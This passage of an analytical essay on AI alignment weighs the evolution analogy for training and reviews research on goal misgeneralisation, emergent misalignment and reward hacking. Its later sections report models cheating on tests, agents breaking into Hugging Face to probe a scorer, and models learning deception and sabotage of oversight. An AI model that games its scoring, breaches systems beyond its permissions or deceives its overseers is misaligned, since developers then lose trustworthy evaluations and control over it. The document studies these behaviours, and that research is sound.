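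*Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement, suggests that even evolved aliens might lack general kindness. A species that was good at mathematics before it began living in large groups might have evolved precise instincts for helping relatives according to how many genes they share, and never developed goodwill towards anyone else.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference. They argue that gradient descent's finer control makes a model's behaviour follow its training data much more closely.

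Extra capacity can let a network match the desired behaviour in more situations, but it can also let the network learn exceptions. Which effect matters more outside the training data depends on inductive bias, so we can't determine it from the size of the channel.

The difference also makes the two pessimistic arguments hard to combine. If gradient descent only weakly favours compact solutions, it gives little advantage to real friendliness as a shortcut, but also little to a compact planner with a simple goal. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that training will favour planning because it works, even if the planner isn't compact. That answer is reasonable, but it replaces the original argument from compactness with a claim about performance.

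### Evolution built learners

Pope objects that people learn to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. Evolution contributed only indirectly, by producing a learning system with certain rewards. Ancestral humans had no ice cream, so selection couldn't act against a taste for it. On this view, people came to value what their training rewarded, and developers can avoid rewarding things they don't want an AI to value.

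Barnett and colleagues, like Byrnes, compare training to learning within a lifetime. They similarly argue that a network's own training data is a much better guide to the network than what evolution selected for is to the quirks of a brain, since evolution leaves the brain to learn for itself and so tells us little about them. In their example, we can very reliably predict that a child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will come to think so too.

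The strength of this objection to the evolution argument depends on how much of human motivation comes from learning. In his reply to CuriousApe11, Byrnes said he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the school that gives learning a smaller role. Even on Byrnes's view, evolution produced the rewards that guide learning, and sweetness was only a stand-in for nutrition. Developers face a related problem because the scores they use, such as users' approval, are also stand-ins for what they want.

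Yudkowsky and Soares add that culture shapes people's values only because of how human brains respond to it. A different species would have responded differently to the same events, so they don't think developers can simply raise an AI like a child. They also note that people's values differ a lot. Their reply limits what we can conclude from the moneylending example, which concerns a learner whose reactions we already know well. We know less about how a network will generalise from similar lessons. We can learn more from experiments, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution.

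### Correction during training

Developers can watch for unwanted behaviour, change the data and train again, whereas natural selection can't adjust for trouble a drive will cause later. *The Standard Analogy*, a philosophical dialogue by Zack M. Davis, adds that training provides far more detailed guidance than selection does. Selection acts only on the number of surviving offspring, and many odd drives can lead to surviving offspring. Developers can specify billions of inputs with the outputs they want, which leaves less room for an odd drive that happens to produce those outputs.

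Pope also notes that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't connect their rewards to it. A language model, by contrast, learns a great deal about human values from its training data, so developers may be able to connect its motivation to a concept it already has.

However, a model can understand a value without adopting it. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, a model doesn't have to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Training also has to produce the concept developers want rather than another that leads to the same answers, such as "what the developers will approve of". More examples help only if the two concepts lead to different answers in some of them and the people scoring those answers can tell which is right.

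One character in Davis's dialogue thinks post-training is fairly safe because a model gets most of its abilities by imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then steers the model a little, often with a penalty for outputs that the pretrained model would almost never produce. The other character answers that a model trained to seem good will of course seem good. The first argument weakens as developers use more reinforcement learning, because more of the model's abilities come from being trained to score well.

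The two sides also disagree about what happens when correction fails. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a period before AIs could kill everyone and a period after, and argue that any method of control has to work on the first try in the second period. Barnett and colleagues see a long middle period in which AIs could resist some controls but not all, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

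A middle period helps only with problems that become visible during it. A drive that changes behaviour only when an AI has a realistic chance to seize power could survive many rounds of correction. But the example of contraception doesn't show that this would happen. People weren't hiding their wish for sex without children, and a breeder watching them could have noticed it.

### Breeding instead of natural selection

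Many critics think animal breeding is a better comparison, because breeders choose what to select for. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy for this reason, and says breeding suggests a "much more tentative" conclusion than natural selection does. If people were bred to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have those traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he finds it plausible that it would fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

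Dogs offer some support. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands, which produce stress hormones, and they respond strongly to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. However, one supporter of the comparison concedes that superintelligent dogs might not create a world that people would want, because the dogs might prefer to replace humans with owners they liked even better.

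A commenter quoted Christiano and asked how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, would respond. One of its staff gave a personal reply that used tigers as an example. A tiger's prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for camouflage produced an animal that looks bright orange to us. The tiger's colour could vary in ways its prey couldn't detect, and an AI may likewise vary in ways that developers' tests don't detect. Dog breeders start with an animal whose traits they know well, yet they still produced bulldogs and pugs that have trouble breathing.

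Davis's dialogue gives examples in which the breeders' measure caused the problem. Selecting for small groups of insects led to insects that ate larvae instead of laying fewer eggs. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop led to aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Suppose a bully in a coop of ten lays one extra egg a week but makes each of its nine neighbours lay one fewer. A breeder who chooses the best individual layers will choose bullies, although each one reduces the coop's weekly total by eight eggs. Choosing whole coops by their total would remove the bullies' advantage.

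These cases show that selecting for a high score can produce unwanted traits even when a person chooses how to score. A breeder who understands the mistake can sometimes fix it by changing the score. The comparison with breeding makes the evolution argument less pessimistic, but safety then depends on whether developers notice what they are actually selecting for.

One critic in the discussion with the institute's staff member thought the tiger example neglected inductive bias. Neural networks favour simple functions, which limits how their behaviour can vary outside the tests. The staff member agreed that this bias exists, but doubted that it is strong enough to solve the problem. The critic thought the difficulty was choosing data whose simplest explanation is the behaviour we want. The dispute depends on how networks generalise, which we can't learn from the examples of tigers and dogs.

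### Did evolution fail?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell rejects the premise that human intelligence was a failure by evolution's measure. On a scale where we would expect a typical great ape species to score 1, he puts humans above 10,000 because there are so many of us. He argues that if intelligence usually led species to abandon reproduction, we might expect to find ruins left by earlier intelligent species that had died out, but none are known. He also doubts that contraception was a sudden break, since people have used forms of it for at least 5,000 years.

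Critics replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but also lowers everyone's offspring as it spreads, by 10% once everyone has it. The gene will still spread, and a previously stable population will then shrink by about 5.5% each generation. By this standard, people who could have more surviving children but choose not to are failing to do what selection favours, however many humans there are.

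Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, so a gene that drives its species to extinction eventually disappears too. His critics accept that this happens but think selection within a species is much stronger. They accuse him of looking at what evolution produced and calling that its goal. Davis's dialogue shows that how closely people's desires match what they were selected for depends heavily on how we describe selection. The match looks much closer if we say that selection favoured mating, hunting, making allies and avoiding disease.

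Birth rates don't settle the question either. One commenter gives the world average as 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, but many rich countries are below 2.1. If the groups with more children keep growing, selection may eventually strengthen the desire for children. But that would be further training, and it could take many generations. An AI that developers had released and could no longer correct would not get further training.

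Cannell's objection does show that a system can develop unintended goals and still do well on the original score. People's desires have kept the species going so far, even though hardly anyone aims to spread their genes. But a high score isn't enough for AI safety, because an AI could keep earning one while harming people.

### Could any evidence count against the argument?

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares have no theory that a test could refute. When a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence, because training would make the model act friendly whatever its goals were. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office, but without specific evidence we have no reason to think so. Yudkowsky and Soares do list cases of real models behaving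 badly, but Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour in those cases looks human rather than alien.

Some commenters replied that an argument about future AIs can be sound before anyone can test it. For example, if current models can't carry out a long deception, the fact that they don't is weak evidence about models that could. Another commenter thought it hardly mattered whether an AI's goals were alien, since a superintelligent person with selfish goals would also be dangerous.

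These replies are reason to take the argument seriously, but not to be very confident in it. The comparison with the office colleague is also misleading, because we know a lot about what people usually want, and nobody trained the colleague to look generous. Good behaviour in training is therefore weaker evidence about a model than the cookies are about the colleague. It is still some evidence of good goals if a model with bad goals would have been more likely to misbehave.

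Researchers can test parts of the argument. To check whether training creates drives that only correlated with reward, they can build situations where such a drive and the intended goal lead to different actions, and see which one the model follows. If early drives persist, changing what a model learns first should change its later choices. The claim that no training method could produce an AI with acceptable goals is much harder to test, because a supporter can dismiss any success by saying that it came before AIs were dangerous.

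### One process, many species

Even a single case can be useful evidence. Suppose that hill climbing produces unintended goals 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under another. If we started out thinking the theories equally likely, and a case chosen at random turned out to have unintended goals, we should then think the first theory nine times as likely as the second. But human evolution isn't a random draw from the set of AI training runs. Adding squirrels and beavers doesn't help much, because the same process produced them, and none of their ancestors had a concept of fitness that selection could have connected to their desires.

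It is also unclear how well an informed observer could have predicted the results of human evolution. Robin Hanson's summary of the book, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, lists ice cream, sucralose and peacocks' tails among the things that would have been very hard to foresee. In Yudkowsky's example, an alien who studied human evolution might expect people to want bear fat with honey and salt. The alien would be wrong about the specific food but right that people crave fat and sugar. In Davis's dialogue, one character thinks aliens could also have predicted that people with advanced technology would care more about sex, sugar and fun than about their genes.

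A prediction at that level might be enough for AI safety, or it might be useless. Developers who knew that a model seeks approval would know where to look for trouble, but not what the model would do to get approval once it had far more power.

Redwood Research's behavioural selection model is a more careful way to make such predictions. In this model, a pattern of thought becomes more likely if it leads to behaviour that causes training to keep it. Its probability also depends on how strongly the learning method favours it to begin with. Human evolution is a good example of the first factor, because a taste for sugar spread through the behaviour it caused. We can learn little from it about the second, because evolution acts on a genome that has to build a brain, and may favour very different patterns from gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights directly.

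## Which unexpected behaviours have trained models shown, and which picture predicted them?

The best-documented unexpected behaviours mostly reflect what training rewarded or what the model had learned earlier. This is evidence against the idea that a model will do arbitrary things outside its training data. It is much weaker evidence for hill climbing over guess and check, because both methods tend to find simple rules, and a simple rule is enough to explain several of the cases.

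### What each picture predicts

If training picked at random, with equal probability, from all the functions that fit the data, a model's answers to new inputs would be unrelated to anything it had learned. The network that learned to add shows that real training doesn't work this way.

Guess and check tends to return simple functions, so it predicts surprises caused by a simple rule that happens to fit the training data. Under guess and check, neither the order of the examples nor any behaviour rewarded along the way can affect which function is returned.

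Hill climbing predicts many of the same unexpected behaviours as random search, since it also often finds simple rules. It also predicts behaviours that depend on the path training took, such as a habit that helped early in training and then persisted.

It is easy to give hill climbing too much credit for predicting unexpected behaviours. If a behaviour earns a high reward, it fits both pictures, because guess and check also keeps only models that score well. A case favours hill climbing only if it depends on something else, such as the order of training or partial success along the way. Nobody has trained a large model by guess and check, so there is no direct comparison at that scale.

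### Going right instead of getting the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent, a model that chooses actions, to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still played skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal was wrong.

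An agent that ignores the coin can still hit it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it every one of the 114 times it got there. But a second part of the system, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates next to the wall. The two parts had trained together on the same levels and learned different substitutes for the coin.

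Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent pursue it much more often. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 55% of those levels, it loses only 2% × 45% = 0.9% of the total reward, so even a small loss can change which rule training finds. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to get coins wherever they were. A rule that worked only in the last fifth would have fitted the training levels equally well but needed an extra condition.

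CoinRun fits both pictures, because "go right" is a simple rule that earns full reward in training, and guess and check might well have found it too. The behaviour was also consistent across random seeds, so it didn't depend on chance in a single run.

In another test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape, as in Hubinger's example with coloured shapes. This is evidence of an inductive bias, but it doesn't show whether the bias comes from the network or the search.

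The result that best fits hill climbing comes from a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

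Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to seek keys because it came across them more often than it earned rewards. Frequent partial success would help a hill climber but not guess and check. Still, "collect keys" is also a simple rule that scores well when keys are scarce, so this result doesn't rule out guess and check either.

### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

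*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Training on code, even flawed code, was therefore not enough to cause it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, mentions a survey conducted before the result was published, in which experts found it highly unexpected. Neither picture deserves much credit for predicting the result, since the explanations came afterwards.

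*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information than a written example. The researchers infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

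To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They started with 2.1 million features and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. They then turned these up and down and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. Turning up one of them, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original GPT-4o misbehave. Turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

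Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models to text in a million web documents, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Amplifying single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. These results support the view that fine-tuning strengthens characters the model learned in pretraining, though finding related stories does not prove that they created the features.

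### Why the change might spread

A small example shows how an existing feature could spread the effect of narrow training. Suppose training has to raise a model's tendency to write insecure code by a fixed amount. It can change one weight, u, that affects only code, or another, v, that strengthens a general villain feature. The tendency to write insecure code rises by

change in u + 3 × change in v

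and the tendency to cause harm on every other subject rises by 3 × the change in v. The slope for v is three times the slope for u, so gradient descent changes v three times as much. Each unit of change in v also has three times the effect, so v produces 9/10 of the total. Harm on other subjects therefore rises by 90% as much as insecure code does. If v had only a tenth of u's effect on code, and the same small effect elsewhere, about 1% of the change would spread.

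If random search starts from the same point, draws the changes to u and v independently from the same bell curve, and keeps only the draws that raise the tendency by the required amount, v again accounts for 90% of the increase on average. Emergent misalignment is therefore consistent with both gradient descent and random search when they start from a pretrained model. If we instead drew all the weights from scratch, they would also have to fit the pretraining text, and nobody knows whether the resulting model would contain the same villain feature.

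Another explanation is that the general solution, "be harmful", is simpler than the narrow one, "be harmful only when writing code", which adds a condition. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models reached the general solution much more easily than the narrow one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the route taken during training affects how the model behaves. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using five different schedules for the step size. If some routes led to a better-behaved solution, they would expect at least one run to behave clearly better on other subjects with an equal or lower training loss. No run did, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they collected more answers.

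The starting model did matter somewhat. The misaligned models' scores on individual questions correlated with the pretrained model's scores at about 0.3 on average, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. The model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. This fits a search that builds on its starting point, but random search near the same model would also keep much of it. All five schedules used gradient training, so the experiment can't compare the two searches. Fine-tuning a model on the same insecure code with evolution strategies would be a fairer test, but there seems to be no such published comparison.

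The cause of emergent misalignment is still in dispute. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that researchers have supported rival explanations with different models, data and training methods, so the results don't show which explanation is right. The team trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. The team trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may come from variation between runs rather than from the models or datasets.

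### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to fix the models, largely because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

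A model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble its training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 8.7% were when the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned to link harm to the sea, although it was trained only on recipes.

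Insecure code had a stronger effect. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers in a code-like format. In another experiment, researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples. These models could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained code-related cues.

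This last result shows that earlier training can have effects that later training doesn't remove, as hill climbing predicts. A model picked at random from all those that fit the harmless examples would not be especially likely to misbehave around code. But mixing the two kinds of data had a similar effect, so the order wasn't essential. A model picked at random from those that fit the whole mixture might also connect code with harm.

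### What models learn from cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that reward hacking can also lead to emergent misalignment. They observed this in the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its own products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further training on human feedback left one model misaligned only in some contexts.

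The Anthropic researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which meant changing the instructions during training to say that reward hacking was allowed. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating spread less to other kinds of misbehaviour. This may be because a model that follows instructions will cheat when told it is allowed to, so training changes its general behaviour less.

The same cheating can therefore have different side effects depending on the instructions that come with it. This counts against any prediction based only on which actions earned a reward. This result doesn't favour one search over the other, because the instructions are part of the model's input, and changing them changes which models fit the data, whichever search is used.

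Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on three datasets without reinforcement learning. It prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the permissive instruction then triggered it. Harmless instructions with a similar form also triggered it, even some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or including written reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

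Reward hacking doesn't always lead to misalignment this broad. Wang and colleagues studied it on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

### Cheating and score-seeking in 2026

Newer models have cheated in striking ways, but these cases give little information about how the cheating arose in training. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test, or using a strategy that the task forbids, as cheating.

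The cheating made it hard to measure the model's ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in its documentation.

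A model trained on automatically scored tasks might well learn to look for flaws in the scoring, as hill climbing predicts. But guess and check would also keep a model that cheated successfully. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on training alone.

A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members co-wrote, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked and less at finding the answers.

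Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They also believed that the scorer would read their records to check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer. Their interest in the scorer fits with their having been trained on scores. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which a simple drive to raise their own scores would not explain. One researcher noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may be part of the reason.

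The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether the behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. Until someone does this, we can't use the cheating or the attack to decide between the two pictures, because the same behaviour could come from a habit that training rewarded directly, from a general rule about completing tasks, or mostly from the unusual conditions of the test.

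### Does behaviour mostly follow the training data?

A rival reading of all these cases is that surprises are rare given how much people use AI models, and that behaviour mostly follows the training data. Several of the experiments support this. Domingues and colleagues trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and found almost no emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data written by people instead of deliberately bad advice from a model, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* concludes that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied.

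A result from Zhang and colleagues fits this reading less well. They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted chemistry answers from a public question site. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some.

Developers can also train some unwanted behaviour away. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose and test new training methods and data for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Anthropic reports that the agents found fixes for all ten without reducing the models' abilities. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap in safety scores, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

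This is good evidence that changing the training can correct a failure once researchers can measure it. It doesn't test either picture of the search, since both predict that different data will give different behaviour. The results on tests the agents had not used make it less likely that the fixes only taught the models to pass particular questions. But the results from Dubiński and colleagues show why a fix can look complete until someone tries the right cue.

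"Behaviour follows the data" is also too vague to predict much. The CoinRun agent followed its training data, since going right had earned the reward in every level, but the data didn't determine whether it should go right or get the coin.

It is harder to judge from these studies how often surprises occur in ordinary use, because researchers chose many of the prompts to bring out bad behaviour. Even a low rate can matter at scale. If a model had a billion conversations a day and misbehaved in one in a million, it would misbehave 1,000 times a day. Rates also vary with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on long software tasks that METR could not reliably measure its ability. A test of short, ordinary questions might never have revealed this cheating.
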